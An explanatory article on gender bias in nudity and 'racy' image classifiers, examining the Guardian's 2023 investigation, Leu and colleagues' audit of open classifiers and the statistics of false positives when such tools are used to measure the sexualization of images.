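# Gender bias in nudity and "racy" image classifiers, and what it does to counts of sexual images

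## What do nudity and raciness classifiers do, and how did they become measuring instruments?

An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier is a model that scores images, mainly for nudity and sexual content. Technology companies built these classifiers to keep pornography off their platforms and out of the image collections they use to train other models. Researchers and journalists have since also used them to measure how sexual a set of images is, by running a classifier over the set and reporting the share it flags.

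In 2023, the Guardian reported that several commercial classifiers flagged ordinary pictures of women more readily than ordinary pictures of men. This kind of bias can distort a study of whether an image generator sexualizes women more than men. In a made-up example, a researcher generates 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a classifier flags 180 of the women (18%) and 60 of the men (6%). She concludes that the generator sexualizes women three times as often. She may be right, but a biased classifier could produce the same percentages even if the generator treated women and men alike.

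### From picture to percentage

The route from a picture to her percentage is short, and Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe it for three classifiers that other researchers had already put to work. The software first shrinks the picture to a fixed size, 224 by 224 pixels for two of the classifiers and 299 by 299 for the other. A neural network turns the pixels into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that images the network treats as alike get similar lists. A last component boils the embedding down to a score, usually between 0 and 1. Somebody picks a threshold, and every image that scores above it gets the label "NSFW". If C(I) is the score of image I and th is the threshold, the label y(I) is

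y(I) = 1 if C(I) > th, and 0 otherwise.

The researcher adds up the labels and divides by the number of images to get the observed rate, which is 18% for the women in her case. Leu and colleagues do the same calculation on collections that they take to contain no NSFW images, so every flag counts as a mistake and the average is a false positive rate. Only outside knowledge of the pictures can settle whether a given percentage is an observed rate or a false positive rate.

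A score is the model's confidence that a picture belongs in the category, so a picture that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more explicit than one that scores 0.6. An audit that averages "racy" scores separately for women and men therefore compares the model's average confidence for each group, which may or may not track how much skin or sex the pictures show.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a convolutional network, a standard image-recognition model that learns categories from labelled examples. The one that Leu and colleagues tested gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 in five categories: porn, sexy, neutral, hentai (sexual drawings in the style of Japanese comics) and drawings. They counted a picture as NSFW when its porn score passed 0.7, so a swimsuit photograph with a high "sexy" score and a low "porn" score would not count. Including the "sexy" category to capture suggestive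 pictures could produce a larger count from the same model. NudeNet, a detector common in research on image generators, is also a network that its makers trained from scratch.

A method that needs less computation starts from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space, so that a photograph of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". The builder leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a small network on its embeddings. LAION, the organization behind the LAION-5B collection of image-text pairs from the web, released a classifier of this kind. It adds three layers to CLIP and gives each image a score from 0 to 1. LAION trained it on about 242,000 images but did not specify how it chose them. The small network can use only the information CLIP has encoded, including any link that CLIP has learned between women and sexual captions.

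Other systems skip training and compare the picture with a list of sexual words. The safety checker in Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, compares the CLIP embedding of each generated image with the embeddings of a fixed set of sexual concepts. If the similarity to any one of them exceeds a threshold, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the picture. Leu and colleagues count 17 concepts and say that nobody has revealed what they are. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), who compared image safety classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, count 20, including "nude", "sex" and "porn". Leu and colleagues also found that the checker flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because their shapes lie close to one of the hidden concepts. Q16, another classifier that researchers often use, compares the picture with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for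 morally negative ones, so its flags may have nothing to do with sex.

The newest approach is to ask a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written instruction and answers in words, to classify the image. Qu and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-4V and two open models. The first asked whether the image was safe or unsafe, the second supplied a definition of unsafe content, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition and adhere to the new one. The models often answered in long sentences, so the team trained a separate language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. This method gives no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Readers can inspect any definition given in the prompt, but the team added the third prompt because they worried that a model might keep applying its own.

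All 2,000 of the pictures in the researcher's example are synthetic, which is a further problem whichever design she picks. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on real-world images, including NudeNet, do worse on AI-generated ones. Artistic styles and grids of several pictures in one frame cause errors.

### What the vendors mean by "racy", "suggestive" and "explicit"

Many audits use a paid commercial service instead of these open models. The service returns a classification and little else, and what the classification means depends on the vendor's definitions. Google publishes its definitions in *AnnotateImageResponse*, a Google Cloud reference page for programmers. Microsoft defines "adult" and "racy" in the guide to its Image Analysis service, but uses a different scheme for its newer product, Azure AI Content Safety. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses lists of labels.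 A slide deck from AWS (2023) gives the labels used before a redesign in 2024.

| Service | Milder category | Explicit category | What the user gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google SafeSearch | "Racy": may include "skimpy or sheer clothing", "strategically covered nudity", "lewd or provocative poses" and "close-ups of sensitive body areas" | "Adult": may contain "nudity, pornographic images or cartoons, or sexual activities" | One of five words, from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY |
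| Microsoft Image Analysis 3.2 | "Racy": "sexually suggestive in nature", often less explicit than "adult" | "Adult": "explicitly sexual in nature", often with nudity and sexual acts | A yes/no flag and a score from 0 to 1 |
| Microsoft Content Safety | Low: "sexually suggestive behaviors or acts" | Medium: erotic or pornographic scenes without visible penetration. High: "explicit detailed depictions of sexual organs and sexual acts" | A severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 |
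| Amazon Rekognition (2023 labels) | "Suggestive": swimwear or underwear, partial nudity, bare-chested men, revealing clothes, sexual situations | "Explicit Nudity": nudity, graphic nudity, sexual activity, illustrated nudity, adult toys | Label names, each with a confidence value |

The vendors' categories overlap but don't match. Google's list includes poses and close-ups, so a fully dressed person can count as racy. Amazon's 2023 list is based on clothing, so a woman standing on a beach in a swimsuit is "Suggestive" whatever her pose. In a sample response that AWS published, the label "Female Swimwear Or Underwear" and its parent "Suggestive" both have a confidence of 83.55. Some of Amazon's labels name a sex, which bears on whether a gap between women and men is an error at all. Microsoft's definition of "racy" is close to a synonym, so what counts depends on the training labels. Vendors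 also disagree about where explicit content begins. Hive, which sells a competing service, says in its *Visual Moderation* guide that full nudity belongs in its NSFW class even when the genitals and nipples are covered, while Google counts "strategically covered nudity" as racy. The same picture can therefore be explicit for one vendor and only suggestive for another, and two audits that use different vendors may disagree for that reason alone.

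The output formats also limit the researcher. Google's system computes a score between 0 and 1 internally and then converts it into a word, so she can place her threshold at only four points. Microsoft's older service returns the score itself, so she can set the threshold anywhere. Content Safety returns a severity level, which Microsoft intends as a measure of how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, so it is not interchangeable with a confidence score.

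Several of these services have changed since 2023 or are being retired. AWS (2024) announced a new moderation model on February 1, 2024, with 26 additional labels and three tiers of categories instead of two. AWS said that from May 13 it would automatically move customers on the old version to the new one if they had not responded by the end of April. An audit that ran from April to June of that year could therefore have switched models partway through without the researcher changing anything.

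Microsoft is going further by retiring two services. It deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027, with Content Safety as the replacement. Its Image Analysis service still detects adult and racy content in version 3.2, but version 4.0 lacks the feature. Versions 1.0 to 3.1 end on September 13, 2026, and the whole Image Analysis interface shuts down on September 25, 2028. The alternatives Microsoft recommends include its GPT models, which would replace a purpose-built classifier with a vision-language model that takes instructions. After a service shuts down, nobody can rerun an audit that depended on it.

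Google's service looks the most settled. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* still lists "racy" among five categories, and Google says the five likelihood words should keep results highly stable when the underlying model changes. But in an informal test for its company blog, HUMAN Protocol ran pictures through SafeSearch in 2025 and again in 2026, and SafeSearch flagged one picture of violent human interaction the first time but not the second. This is weak evidence, since it is a single image and not a sexual one, but a researcher who compares this year's counts with last year's should rerun some of the old pictures.

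### From filter to instrument

These vendors built their classifiers for content moderation, not research. In *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* (2016), Sara Robinson, a developer advocate at Google, introduced SafeSearch detection to programmers as a way to avoid checking every uploaded picture by hand. She named messaging apps as a main customer and reported over 100 million requests since that April. The service had no "racy" category yet. AWS's *detect-moderation-labels* page gives the example of a customer who wants to block nudity but allow suggestive pictures.

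Researchers first used the tools for the same purpose, filtering images. The RedCaps team used the five-category network described above to filter its collection of captioned images. The same tools can also be used to report what a dataset contains. Birhane and Prabhu used the same network to detect abusive content in existing image datasets, and LAION applied Q16 and an NSFW detector to report unsafe images in its own collections. Researchers later extended the method to image generators, and Qu and colleagues note that extensive research uses Q16 and NudeNet to evaluate how safe the generators are. Classifiers are attractive because checking thousands of pictures by eye is slow, and Leu and colleagues point to evidence that the work damages annotators' mental health.

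Whether a classifier is accurate enough to use as a filter or as a measuring instrument depends on two error rates. For example, 20 out of 100 pictures might be sexual under some stated definition.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not sexual | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of sexual pictures that the classifier flags, which in this example is 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-sexual pictures that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The classifier therefore flags 26 of the 100 pictures, an observed rate of 26%, when the true rate is 20%. In a real test, Leu and colleagues ran the word-list classifier over 11,685 photographs with no people in them, and it flagged 131, a false positive rate of 1.1%.

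Calculating either rate requires knowing which pictures are sexual, and people do not fully agree on such judgments. When Qu and colleagues labelled 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or unusable, across 11 kinds of unsafe content, their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A company that filters uploads can tolerate the errors in the table above. Robinson advised choosing the cut-off according to how much false positives matter. A company worried about wrongful removal could remove only pictures rated VERY_LIKELY, while one more worried about missing something could flag and review everything rated POSSIBLE or higher. A reviewer would then see the eight innocent pictures and let them through. This takes some staff time, but a missed pornographic image on a children's site could do the company far more harm. The people in the pictures are worse off when nobody reviews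 the flags, and Leu and colleagues argue that filters of this kind can further reduce the number of images of women in datasets that already contain too few.

No one reviews the flags on the researcher's 2,000 pictures, so every false flag goes into her result. Suppose the table describes 100 pictures of women, and that 100 pictures of men also include 20 sexual ones, of which the classifier again catches 18. It wrongly flags only 2 of the other 80 pictures of men. In total it flags 26 pictures of women and 20 of men, and the researcher reports a gap that does not exist. The classifier was right about 186 of the 200 pictures, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 93% accuracy, and she could not have detected the problem from that figure. A mediocre classifier can still be used to compare groups if both its error rates are the same for each group, because it may then shrink a real difference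 but cannot create a false one.

It is hard to establish whether a given classifier meets that condition, especially for the detection rate. Anyone with a collection of harmless photographs can measure false positives, but measuring detection requires a collection of sexual images with reliable labels. Leu and colleagues decided against using one because they knew of no reliable dataset and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material, so their audit covers only false positives.

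## What did the Guardian investigation test, and how much does it show?

The best-known test of commercial classifiers is also mainly about false positives. In February 2023, the Guardian published *‘There Is No Standard’*, an investigation by Gianluca Mauro, an AI entrepreneur, and Hilke Schellmann, a reporter and professor at New York University. They used image-moderation tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon to analyze hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising, or undergoing medical tests that involve partial nudity. They concluded that the tools tag women in everyday situations as sexually suggestive and rate them as racier than men in comparable pictures, and that social media companies using these or similar tools had suppressed the reach of countless images of women's bodies. Their evidence about the scores is much stronger than their evidence about suppression.

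### The scores

The article gives results for only a few of the hundreds of pictures.

| Picture | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a clinical breast examination | 82% "explicitly sexual in nature" | Highest raciness rating | "Explicit nudity" |
| Pregnant belly | 90% "sexually suggestive in nature" | "Very likely" racy | Not reported |
| Two women in underwear | 96%, racy | Not reported | Not reported |
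| Two men in underwear | 14%, not racy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mauro, bare-chested in long pants | Below 22% racy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mauro wearing a bra | 97% racy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mauro with a bra held beside him | 99% racy | Not reported | Not reported |

Judging by the article's wording, the examination's 82% is a score for Microsoft's "adult" category and the belly's 90% is a score for "racy". So the numbers don't mean that the software rated the belly as more sexual than the examination.

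Both results look like clear mistakes if the aim is to find sexual images. The US National Cancer Institute released the examination photograph to show how the procedure works. Amazon's label is easier to defend than Microsoft's, because a breast examination does involve nudity. Amazon told the reporters that its service "does not determine the appropriateness" of content and only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate. That answer is reasonable for a company that employs moderators, but it doesn't help a researcher who simply counts the labels.

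However, the article gives no score for a similar picture of a man in either case. It could have included a man having his chest examined by a doctor and, as a rough counterpart to the pregnant woman, a man with a large bare belly. Without such pictures, these results show false positives on photographs of women, but not that they are more common than on photographs of men.

The underwear photographs allow a comparison, and Microsoft's scores for them differ by more than 80 points. But these are only two photographs, of different people, and the Guardian article does not say how closely the poses, framing or amount of bare skin matched. The article gives only Microsoft's scores for this pair, and it gives all three companies' results only for the breast examination picture. Schellmann later advised other reporters to compare the results of competing tools on the same material, according to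 *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

A high score also doesn't always mean that Microsoft's software classifies a picture as racy or adult. In October 2021, a user of Microsoft's help forum, 2JK (2021), complained in *Azure computer vision and text moderation scoring criteria* that a picture of a flag had scored above 0.8 for "racy" and above 0.7 for "adult", although the yes/no result was "no" for both. The Guardian gives both the score and the yes/no result for the underwear photographs, but only the score, 82%, for the breast examination, so the result for that picture may also have been "no". The forum complaint is a single anonymous report, but it suggests that implausibly high scores were not limited to pictures of women.

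### What the bra test isolates

Mauro then photographed himself to find out what raised the scores from Microsoft's classifier. With a bare chest and long pants, he scored below 22% for raciness. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%. When he held the bra beside him instead, it was 99%.

The same man appears in all three pictures, so his body cannot explain the jump. The bra almost certainly does, and the jump occurred even when he was not wearing it. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told the reporters that the software was treating a bra as inherently racy, when for many women it is ordinary clothing.

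The test that added a bra to a man is the best controlled in the investigation, but it included no women, so it cannot show that the classifier reacts to women's bodies. The bra raised the man's score from under 22% to 97%. This may offer another explanation for the underwear photographs, in which the two men scored 14% and the two women 96%. If the women were wearing bras, the garment alone could account for nearly the whole gap. The classifier may also react to women's bodies, but a score near 100% leaves little room for a second effect to show.

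It is also unclear why the bra had this effect. The classifier may have learned that bras are common in sexual photographs, or it may have treated the bra as a sign that the picture contained a woman. It could even have learned something specific about men pictured with bras. A few more photographs would help to separate these explanations:

- a bra on a hanger with nobody in the frame, to see whether the garment is enough
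- a man and a woman wearing the same bra in the same pose
- a man and a woman wearing the same T-shirt in the same pose, to see whether a gap remains without any underwear

The article gives one score per setup and does not report how much the score varies between two nearly identical photographs. Measuring that variation would require several shots of each setup.

A researcher counting sexual images cannot tell from the bra test whether her classifier reacts only to bras or to women's bodies, and the difference can affect her counts. A classifier that reacts only to bras will flag more women than men in underwear photographs, but it should flag both equally often in office clothes. One that reacts to women's bodies would flag more women in office clothes too.

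Others left out some of this detail when they retold the story. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supported the investigation, wrote in *AI Embeds Bias on Social Media* (2023) that being shirtless had not raised Mauro's score. The article gives no score for Mauro fully dressed, so readers cannot check this.

### The LinkedIn posts

Mauro had become suspicious because of a post on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In May 2021 he published a post with a picture of two women in tube tops, and it got 29 views in an hour. His posts usually got about 1,000. He uploaded the same text with a different picture and got 849 views in an hour. In another experiment, with the two underwear photographs, the picture of the women got 8 views in an hour and the picture of the men got 655.

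These differences are large, and both pictures of women reached far fewer people than Mauro's posts usually do, so something probably held those posts back. A classifier's raciness score is only one possible cause. LinkedIn told the reporters that it moderates posts with automated techniques, human reviewers and reports from members, and that its feed algorithms favor content that helps members professionally. A complaint from one member might have produced the same numbers. So might a ranking system that predicted few clicks, or one that stopped showing the post after the first few readers scrolled past it. In the first experiment, the two posts also went up one after the other with identical text, so the order could have affected the results.

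The reporters also did not show that LinkedIn uses the Microsoft tool they tested. They wrote that platforms "seem to leverage" such algorithms. To show that a classifier suppressed the posts, they would have needed evidence that LinkedIn ran this classifier or a similar one, that LinkedIn restricted the posts because of their scores, and that the restriction caused the fall in views.

A better experiment would post many pictures, several times each, in random order and from several accounts. It would include pictures of women with low raciness scores and pictures of men with high ones, such as the picture of Mauro in a bra. If high-scoring pictures consistently got fewer views, whether they showed men or women, the classifier would be a much more likely cause. If pictures of women got few views even with low scores, the cause would probably be something else.

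AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, tried something closer to this on Instagram and found no sign of suppression. Its *Undress or fail* compared what a set of accounts posted with what appeared in volunteers' feeds. A computer program found women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 362 posts, or 21% of the total. Such posts made up 30% of what the volunteers saw from those accounts. Posts with women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to appear, and posts with bare-chested men were 28% more likely. The group cautioned that the pattern might not apply to all users. It also might not apply to LinkedIn, and Instagram could promote some revealing pictures while removing others. Even so, a few LinkedIn posts are not enough to conclude that platforms generally hide pictures of women in underwear.

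The Guardian's interviews show that Instagram did restrict some women's pictures. Instagram told Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, that it was taking down some of her photographs or keeping them off its explore tab. The reporters ran some of her work through the three tools, which rated pictures as racy, nudity or even explicitly sexual. But they had no access to whatever software Instagram used on the same pictures, and Meta, its owner, declined to comment. Instagram's written rules also required women to cover their nipples while allowing men to show theirs, so a moderator could have removed some pictures by applying the rules correctly, with no biased classifier involved.

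Later accounts often present the suppression as a result of the scores. GIJN wrote that a 97% score would get Mauro's picture "severely suppressed", but the reporters never tested this by posting the picture. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 469* describes the tools' bias as "resulting in suppression of reach", qualified only by "reportedly".

### Microsoft's reply, and how to settle it

A Google spokesperson replied in general terms, calling this "a complex and evolving space" and saying that the company keeps improving its SafeSearch classifiers. Microsoft disputed the central claim. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, had her team investigate after the journalists contacted her. She said the initial results did not suggest that "those false positives occur at a disproportionately higher rate for women".

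The article quotes no figures from her, so readers cannot compare her results with the Guardian's. Both may be right, because they could have tested different kinds of pictures. Suppose Microsoft checked 10,000 harmless pictures of women and 10,000 of men, including 20 of each in underwear. The classifier wrongly flags 10 of the underwear pictures of women and 1 of those of men. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures, or about 100 for each sex. Its overall error rate is then about 1.1% for women and 1.0% for men. Microsoft could fairly say that it saw no disproportionate gap, while a journalist who tested only underwear pictures would find ten times as many mistakes on women.

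Crampton and the Guardian may also have measured different things. Crampton spoke of false positives, whose number depends on the threshold Microsoft sets, while the Guardian mostly reported scores. And if Microsoft's labelers define a woman in a bra as racy, flagging her is not a false positive. Whether she should count as racy is part of a wider dispute over what the word should mean.

The two sides could settle much of this by testing matched pairs of pictures together. They would need to choose the pictures before anyone saw a score, and have people who had not seen the scores judge which pictures were sexual under a written definition. They would also need to publish every score and yes/no flag, and the model version. Reporting the results separately for underwear, exercise, medical and ordinary pictures would show whether any category had a gap that was not visible in the overall average.

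The full set of pairs matters because even a classifier that treats the sexes equally will produce some pairs that look biased. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the women and 10% of the men in 100 matched pairs of harmless pictures, independently of each other, then on average it will flag only the woman in 9 pairs, only the man in 9, both in 1, and neither in 81. Publishing only the 9 pairs in which it flagged just the woman would make it look strongly biased against women. The useful comparison is between the number of pairs in which it flags only the woman and the number in which it flags only the man. If those numbers were 15 and 3, the result would be unlikely to be chance, since a classifier that treated the sexes equally would split 18 such pairs at least that unevenly, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

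### How far the examples can be generalized

Mauro and Schellmann may well have had a lopsided split of this kind. Nothing suggests that they hid contrary results, and a classifier that treated men and women equally would rarely give such different scores to truly comparable pictures. But their article leaves out how they chose the hundreds of photographs, how many showed men, how often the woman scored higher, and the overall rate for either sex. An accompanying quiz showed more scores for what the Pulitzer Center called "comparable images", but those images were also selected.

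The investigation does not seem to have a published methods note either. Pulitzer Center's *Reporting On (and With) Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists many such notes from projects the center supported, but none for this investigation.

The BBC had already used Google's tool on clothing retailers' websites in 2019, according to an account from the magazine Grazia in the AI Incident Database. The software classed 8% of women's modelling images as racy on high-street sites and 16% on fast-fashion sites. Seven of the companies also had men's sites, where it classed 2% of images as racy. The Guardian article doesn't give rates like these, but the BBC's pictures of women and men were not matched. Retailers may dress and pose women more suggestively than men, so the gap could reflect those choices as well as any bias in the classifier.

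The German broadcaster DW was more open about its methods and published its data, code and method, so other people can check the work. For *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), DW's journalists analyzed over 20,000 images and websites, using Google's classifier to find racy pictures in image searches for women of different nationalities. The classifier tagged over 40% of the pictures for Brazilian and Dominican women as racy and 4% for American women. The journalists looked through every tagged picture before deciding to use the results, which could catch false positives but not racy pictures the classifier had missed. They searched only for women, so the study can't show whether the classifier treats men differently.

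The Guardian's tests would now be difficult to repeat exactly. The article does not name the versions of the tools, and the work took a long time. The first LinkedIn post dates from May 2021, and GIJN places the bra test in January 2023. Microsoft had updated its moderation model in version 3.2 of the service shortly before the first post, according to its notice of April 14, 2021, *Cognitive Services* (2021). The service uses the latest model unless the customer asks for another, so the same picture could get a different score today. Microsoft returns the model's version with each result, so a customer can at least record it. Amazon changed its model in 2024, so its current labels cannot confirm or refute the old ones.

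Microsoft also made casual testing harder for a while. In June 2021, anyone could drag a picture onto its demonstration page and see the scores. By July, the upload button had disappeared, and the reporters needed an account and some code to continue testing. They do not show that their questions prompted the change. In June 2022, Microsoft launched Vision Studio, which let people try several of its image tools without writing code.

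No later study seems to have repeated the investigation on the same three services, although there have since been larger tests of other classifiers. Researchers still cite the Guardian as evidence of bias in NSFW detectors generally. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of image generators, cites it as a caution and then reports flag rates for generated women and men from a different detector. The Guardian's results give good reason to suspect that detector of bias too, but they don't show the size or direction of its error.

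## Do tests on thousands of labelled photos find the same gap?

The Guardian article did not include the overall rates at which each tool flagged women and men. Leu and colleagues published these rates for three open classifiers, but not for the commercial services. They ran the classifiers on 22,734 photographs of people from two collections and counted every flag as a mistake. In both collections, each classifier flagged a larger share of women than of men, but the gap ranged from about 0.01 to almost 18 percentage points.

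### The photographs and the rates

The first collection comes from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), about 3 million captioned pictures that software gathered from the web. Annotators in a project called PHASE had labelled almost 19,000 of them with the perceived gender, age and skin tone of the people shown. The second comes from Microsoft's COCO, a set of about 200,000 photographs of common objects in everyday scenes. Other researchers had labelled perceived gender in 15,762 of these. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same perceived gender, so that each flag could be attributed to one gender. That left 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men from GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men from COCO.

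The threshold was 0.7 both for the five-category network's "porn" score and for LAION's classifier, while Stable Diffusion's safety checker has built-in thresholds.

| Classifier | Photographs | Women flagged | Men flagged | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | GCC | 18.530% | 0.660% | 28 |
| LAION's classifier | COCO | 5.123% | 0.798% | 6.4 |
| Five-category network | GCC | 1.248% | 0.211% | 5.9 |
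| Five-category network | COCO | 0.832% | 0.237% | 3.5 |
| Safety checker | GCC | 5.545% | 4.112% | 1.3 |
| Safety checker | COCO | 1.246% | 1.235% | 1.0 |

LAION's classifier wrongly flagged nearly one in five of the GCC pictures of women and about one in 150 of those of men. It wrongly flagged only one of the 11,685 control pictures, which had no people in them.

The study gives no margins of error, but the counts are large enough to estimate some. The safety checker's COCO rates correspond to 45 flagged pictures of women and 99 of men, so the gap between the rates has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points, and the true gap could be zero or a few tenths of a point in either direction. On GCC the gap was 1.4 points, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tries. The five-category network flagged only 30 pictures of women and 19 of men in COCO.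 Because the set had more than twice as many men, women's pictures were clearly flagged at a higher rate, but the true ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.

The five-category network flagged 10 of the 11,685 pictures without people, which is 0.086%, but the study gives the rate as 0.397%. The number 0.086 appears in the next column, where the average score should be, so the count is probably right and the rate wrong. The network flagged 49 of the 11,628 COCO pictures, or 0.42%, which is about five times the corrected rate for pictures without people, whereas Leu and colleagues concluded that the two rates were similar. The five-category network also makes more mistakes when there are people in the picture.

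The figures for the biggest gap are also inconsistent. The GCC rates for women and men imply that LAION's classifier flagged about 795 pictures, but the reported total is 834. Even if the other 39 were all pictures of men, the men's rate would rise only to 1.2%, and the women's rate would still be about 15 times as high.

### Were all the photographs harmless?

These percentages are false positive rates only if none of the pictures is sexual. Leu and colleagues treated both collections as safe for work and found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. They don't say how many were exceptions, but they describe some flagged pictures as having a more sexually explicit tone and suggest that GCC's looser collection method may have let in more pictures that resemble NSFW content.

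LAION's classifier flagged about 748 of the GCC pictures of women and about 47 of those of men. Suppose we read "most" pessimistically and assume that only half of the flagged pictures of women were harmless, while all of those of men were. The false positive rate for women would fall from 18.5% to about 10%, still some 15 times the rate for men. Sexual pictures in the collection may therefore have inflated the gap, but they are unlikely to have created it. They could account for the safety checker's entire gap on GCC, since that 1.4-point difference would disappear if about 60 of the flagged pictures of women were sexual and none of those of men were.

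The choice of category and threshold is a more serious limit for anyone reusing these numbers. The study ignored the five-category network's "sexy" score, which an audit of suggestive pictures might well include. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* used what appears to be the same network, a model by the developer Gant Laborde, on uncropped generated pictures of women and men. If an audit like that one counts "sexy" pictures, error rates of around 1% are a poor guide to how often it is wrong. The gap between the sexes could be wider on the "sexy" score, because of swimwear and underwear, or narrower if the network also gives bare-chested men high scores.

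Moving the threshold can also change the gap, even within one category. In a made-up case, 60 of 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 40 of 1,000 harmless pictures of men score above 0.5, while 10 of the women's pictures and 1 of the men's score above 0.9. The women's rate is 1.5 times the men's at the 0.5 threshold and 10 times the men's at 0.9, although the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.9. Leu and colleagues tested one threshold per classifier, so their ratios apply to those thresholds.

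### What the heat maps add

The bra test left open whether Microsoft's classifier reacted to women's bodies or only to the garment. Leu and colleagues provide some evidence on this for the open classifiers. They made heat maps of flagged pictures, which color each region by how much it contributed to the score. They used Grad-CAM to make the maps for the five-category network and RISE for the two CLIP-based classifiers. RISE hides random patches of a picture many times and records how the score changes. If the score drops whenever a patch is hidden, that patch gets a warm color.

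For LAION's classifier, the warm colors fell on the face in almost every picture, including the more explicit ones. In one picture, a man next to a woman had much more bare skin, but the map still centered on her face. The five-category network's maps also highlighted women's faces, along with hands and people eating. The network may associate open mouths with sex, or it may mistake a close-up for a large area of bare skin. The safety checker's maps highlighted women's faces less often, and when somebody was eating, the warm colors fell mainly on the food.

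The flagged pictures of men fit this pattern. Leu and colleagues report that many of these men had features that people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity. They concluded that feminine traits alone can trigger a flag, and that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos.

That conclusion goes further than the maps can support. The published maps are selected examples, and there is no count of how often the face dominated in flagged pictures of women compared with flagged pictures of men. The face is also the most informative part of most pictures of people, so hiding it may change almost anything a model predicts about a person. Even a perfect map would show only which parts of a picture affected the
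classifier's result. Those parts could matter because they show that the person is a woman, or because of makeup, an expression, or the tight framing of a portrait. The picture of the woman beside the less dressed man is a single case, and the comparison of rates left out pictures that showed both sexes.

A simple and more convincing test would be to cover the faces in all 11,106 GCC pictures, run LAION's classifier again and compare the new gap with the old one. If the women's rate fell from 18.5% to near the men's 0.7%, faces would account for nearly all of the difference. If it fell only to 12%, most of the gap would have to come from bodies, clothing or surroundings.

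### How much of the gap comes from the photographs?

The women and men in these collections were not matched for clothing, pose or setting. If more of the women were at the beach, a classifier that flags beach pictures would flag women more often even if gender had no effect on its output.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured how much the surroundings of women and men differ in four photograph collections, including COCO and the PHASE pictures from GCC. They reduced each picture to one kind of information and trained a model to predict the person's gender from it. One version used only a list of the objects in the picture, another used the background with the person blacked out, and a third used the picture shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves little more than blobs of color. They used equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would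 be right 50% of the time.

| What the model could use | Correct guesses, COCO | Correct guesses, PHASE (GCC) |
|---|---|---|
| List of objects | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| Background without the person | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Colors | 56.3% | 68.0% |
| Lighting | 51.0% | 60.1% |

A model can correctly predict the gender of the person in a GCC picture two times out of three from the surroundings alone. The surroundings reveal more about gender in GCC than in COCO, and all three NSFW classifiers also had a larger gap on GCC. One would expect this if the photographs contributed to the gap, but the comparison covers only two collections, which also differ in other ways, including how their makers gathered the pictures.

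Hirota and colleagues then checked whether such differences affect measurements of bias. They altered the pictures slightly, for instance by masking 10% of the objects or blurring the background, and measured the bias of several models again. People still recognized the same gender in the altered pictures at least 99.5% of the time. One of the models they tested was a CLIP model with the same architecture (ViT-L/14) as the CLIP encoders in LAION's classifier and the safety checker.

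To measure bias in CLIP, the researchers used neutral descriptions such as "a photo of a doctor" to search a set of images with equal numbers of women and men. They took the 1,000 best matches and calculated how far the results departed from an even split. Masking a tenth of the objects changed this bias score by 15% on COCO and 18% on PHASE. Blurring the background changed it by 15% on COCO and 24% on PHASE. Slightly altering color or brightness changed it by less than 3%.

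Hirota and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are unreliable measures of a model's gender bias. Their results show that background details matter, but these percentages give the size of each change and not its direction, and removing context can make a bias look larger. In the clearest case, a vision-language model called LLaVA-OneVision answered yes-or-no questions about the traits, skills and suitable jobs of people in COCO pictures. It said "yes" for women 1.1 percentage points more often than for men with the original pictures, and 3.0 points more often with blurred backgrounds, so the original backgrounds had reduced the measured gap. That shift is less than 2 points but counts as a 166% change, which helps explain why some of the team's percentages are so large.

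None of this was a test of NSFW classifiers, so it can't give the share of the gap in Leu and colleagues' results that comes from the photographs. Some arithmetic can at least narrow it down. Suppose a classifier ignores gender and reacts only to the kind of picture. It flags a share r(k) of the pictures of each kind k, whoever is in them. If kind k makes up a share w(k) of the women's pictures and m(k) of the men's, then

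women's rate / men's rate = Σ w(k) r(k) / Σ m(k) r(k) ≤ the largest value of w(k) / m(k).

If a classifier ignores gender, the ratio between its flag rates for women and men can't be larger than the ratio for the most unevenly distributed kind of picture. If that kind is beach pictures, and they are three times as common among the women as among the men, the classifier can flag women at most three times as often.

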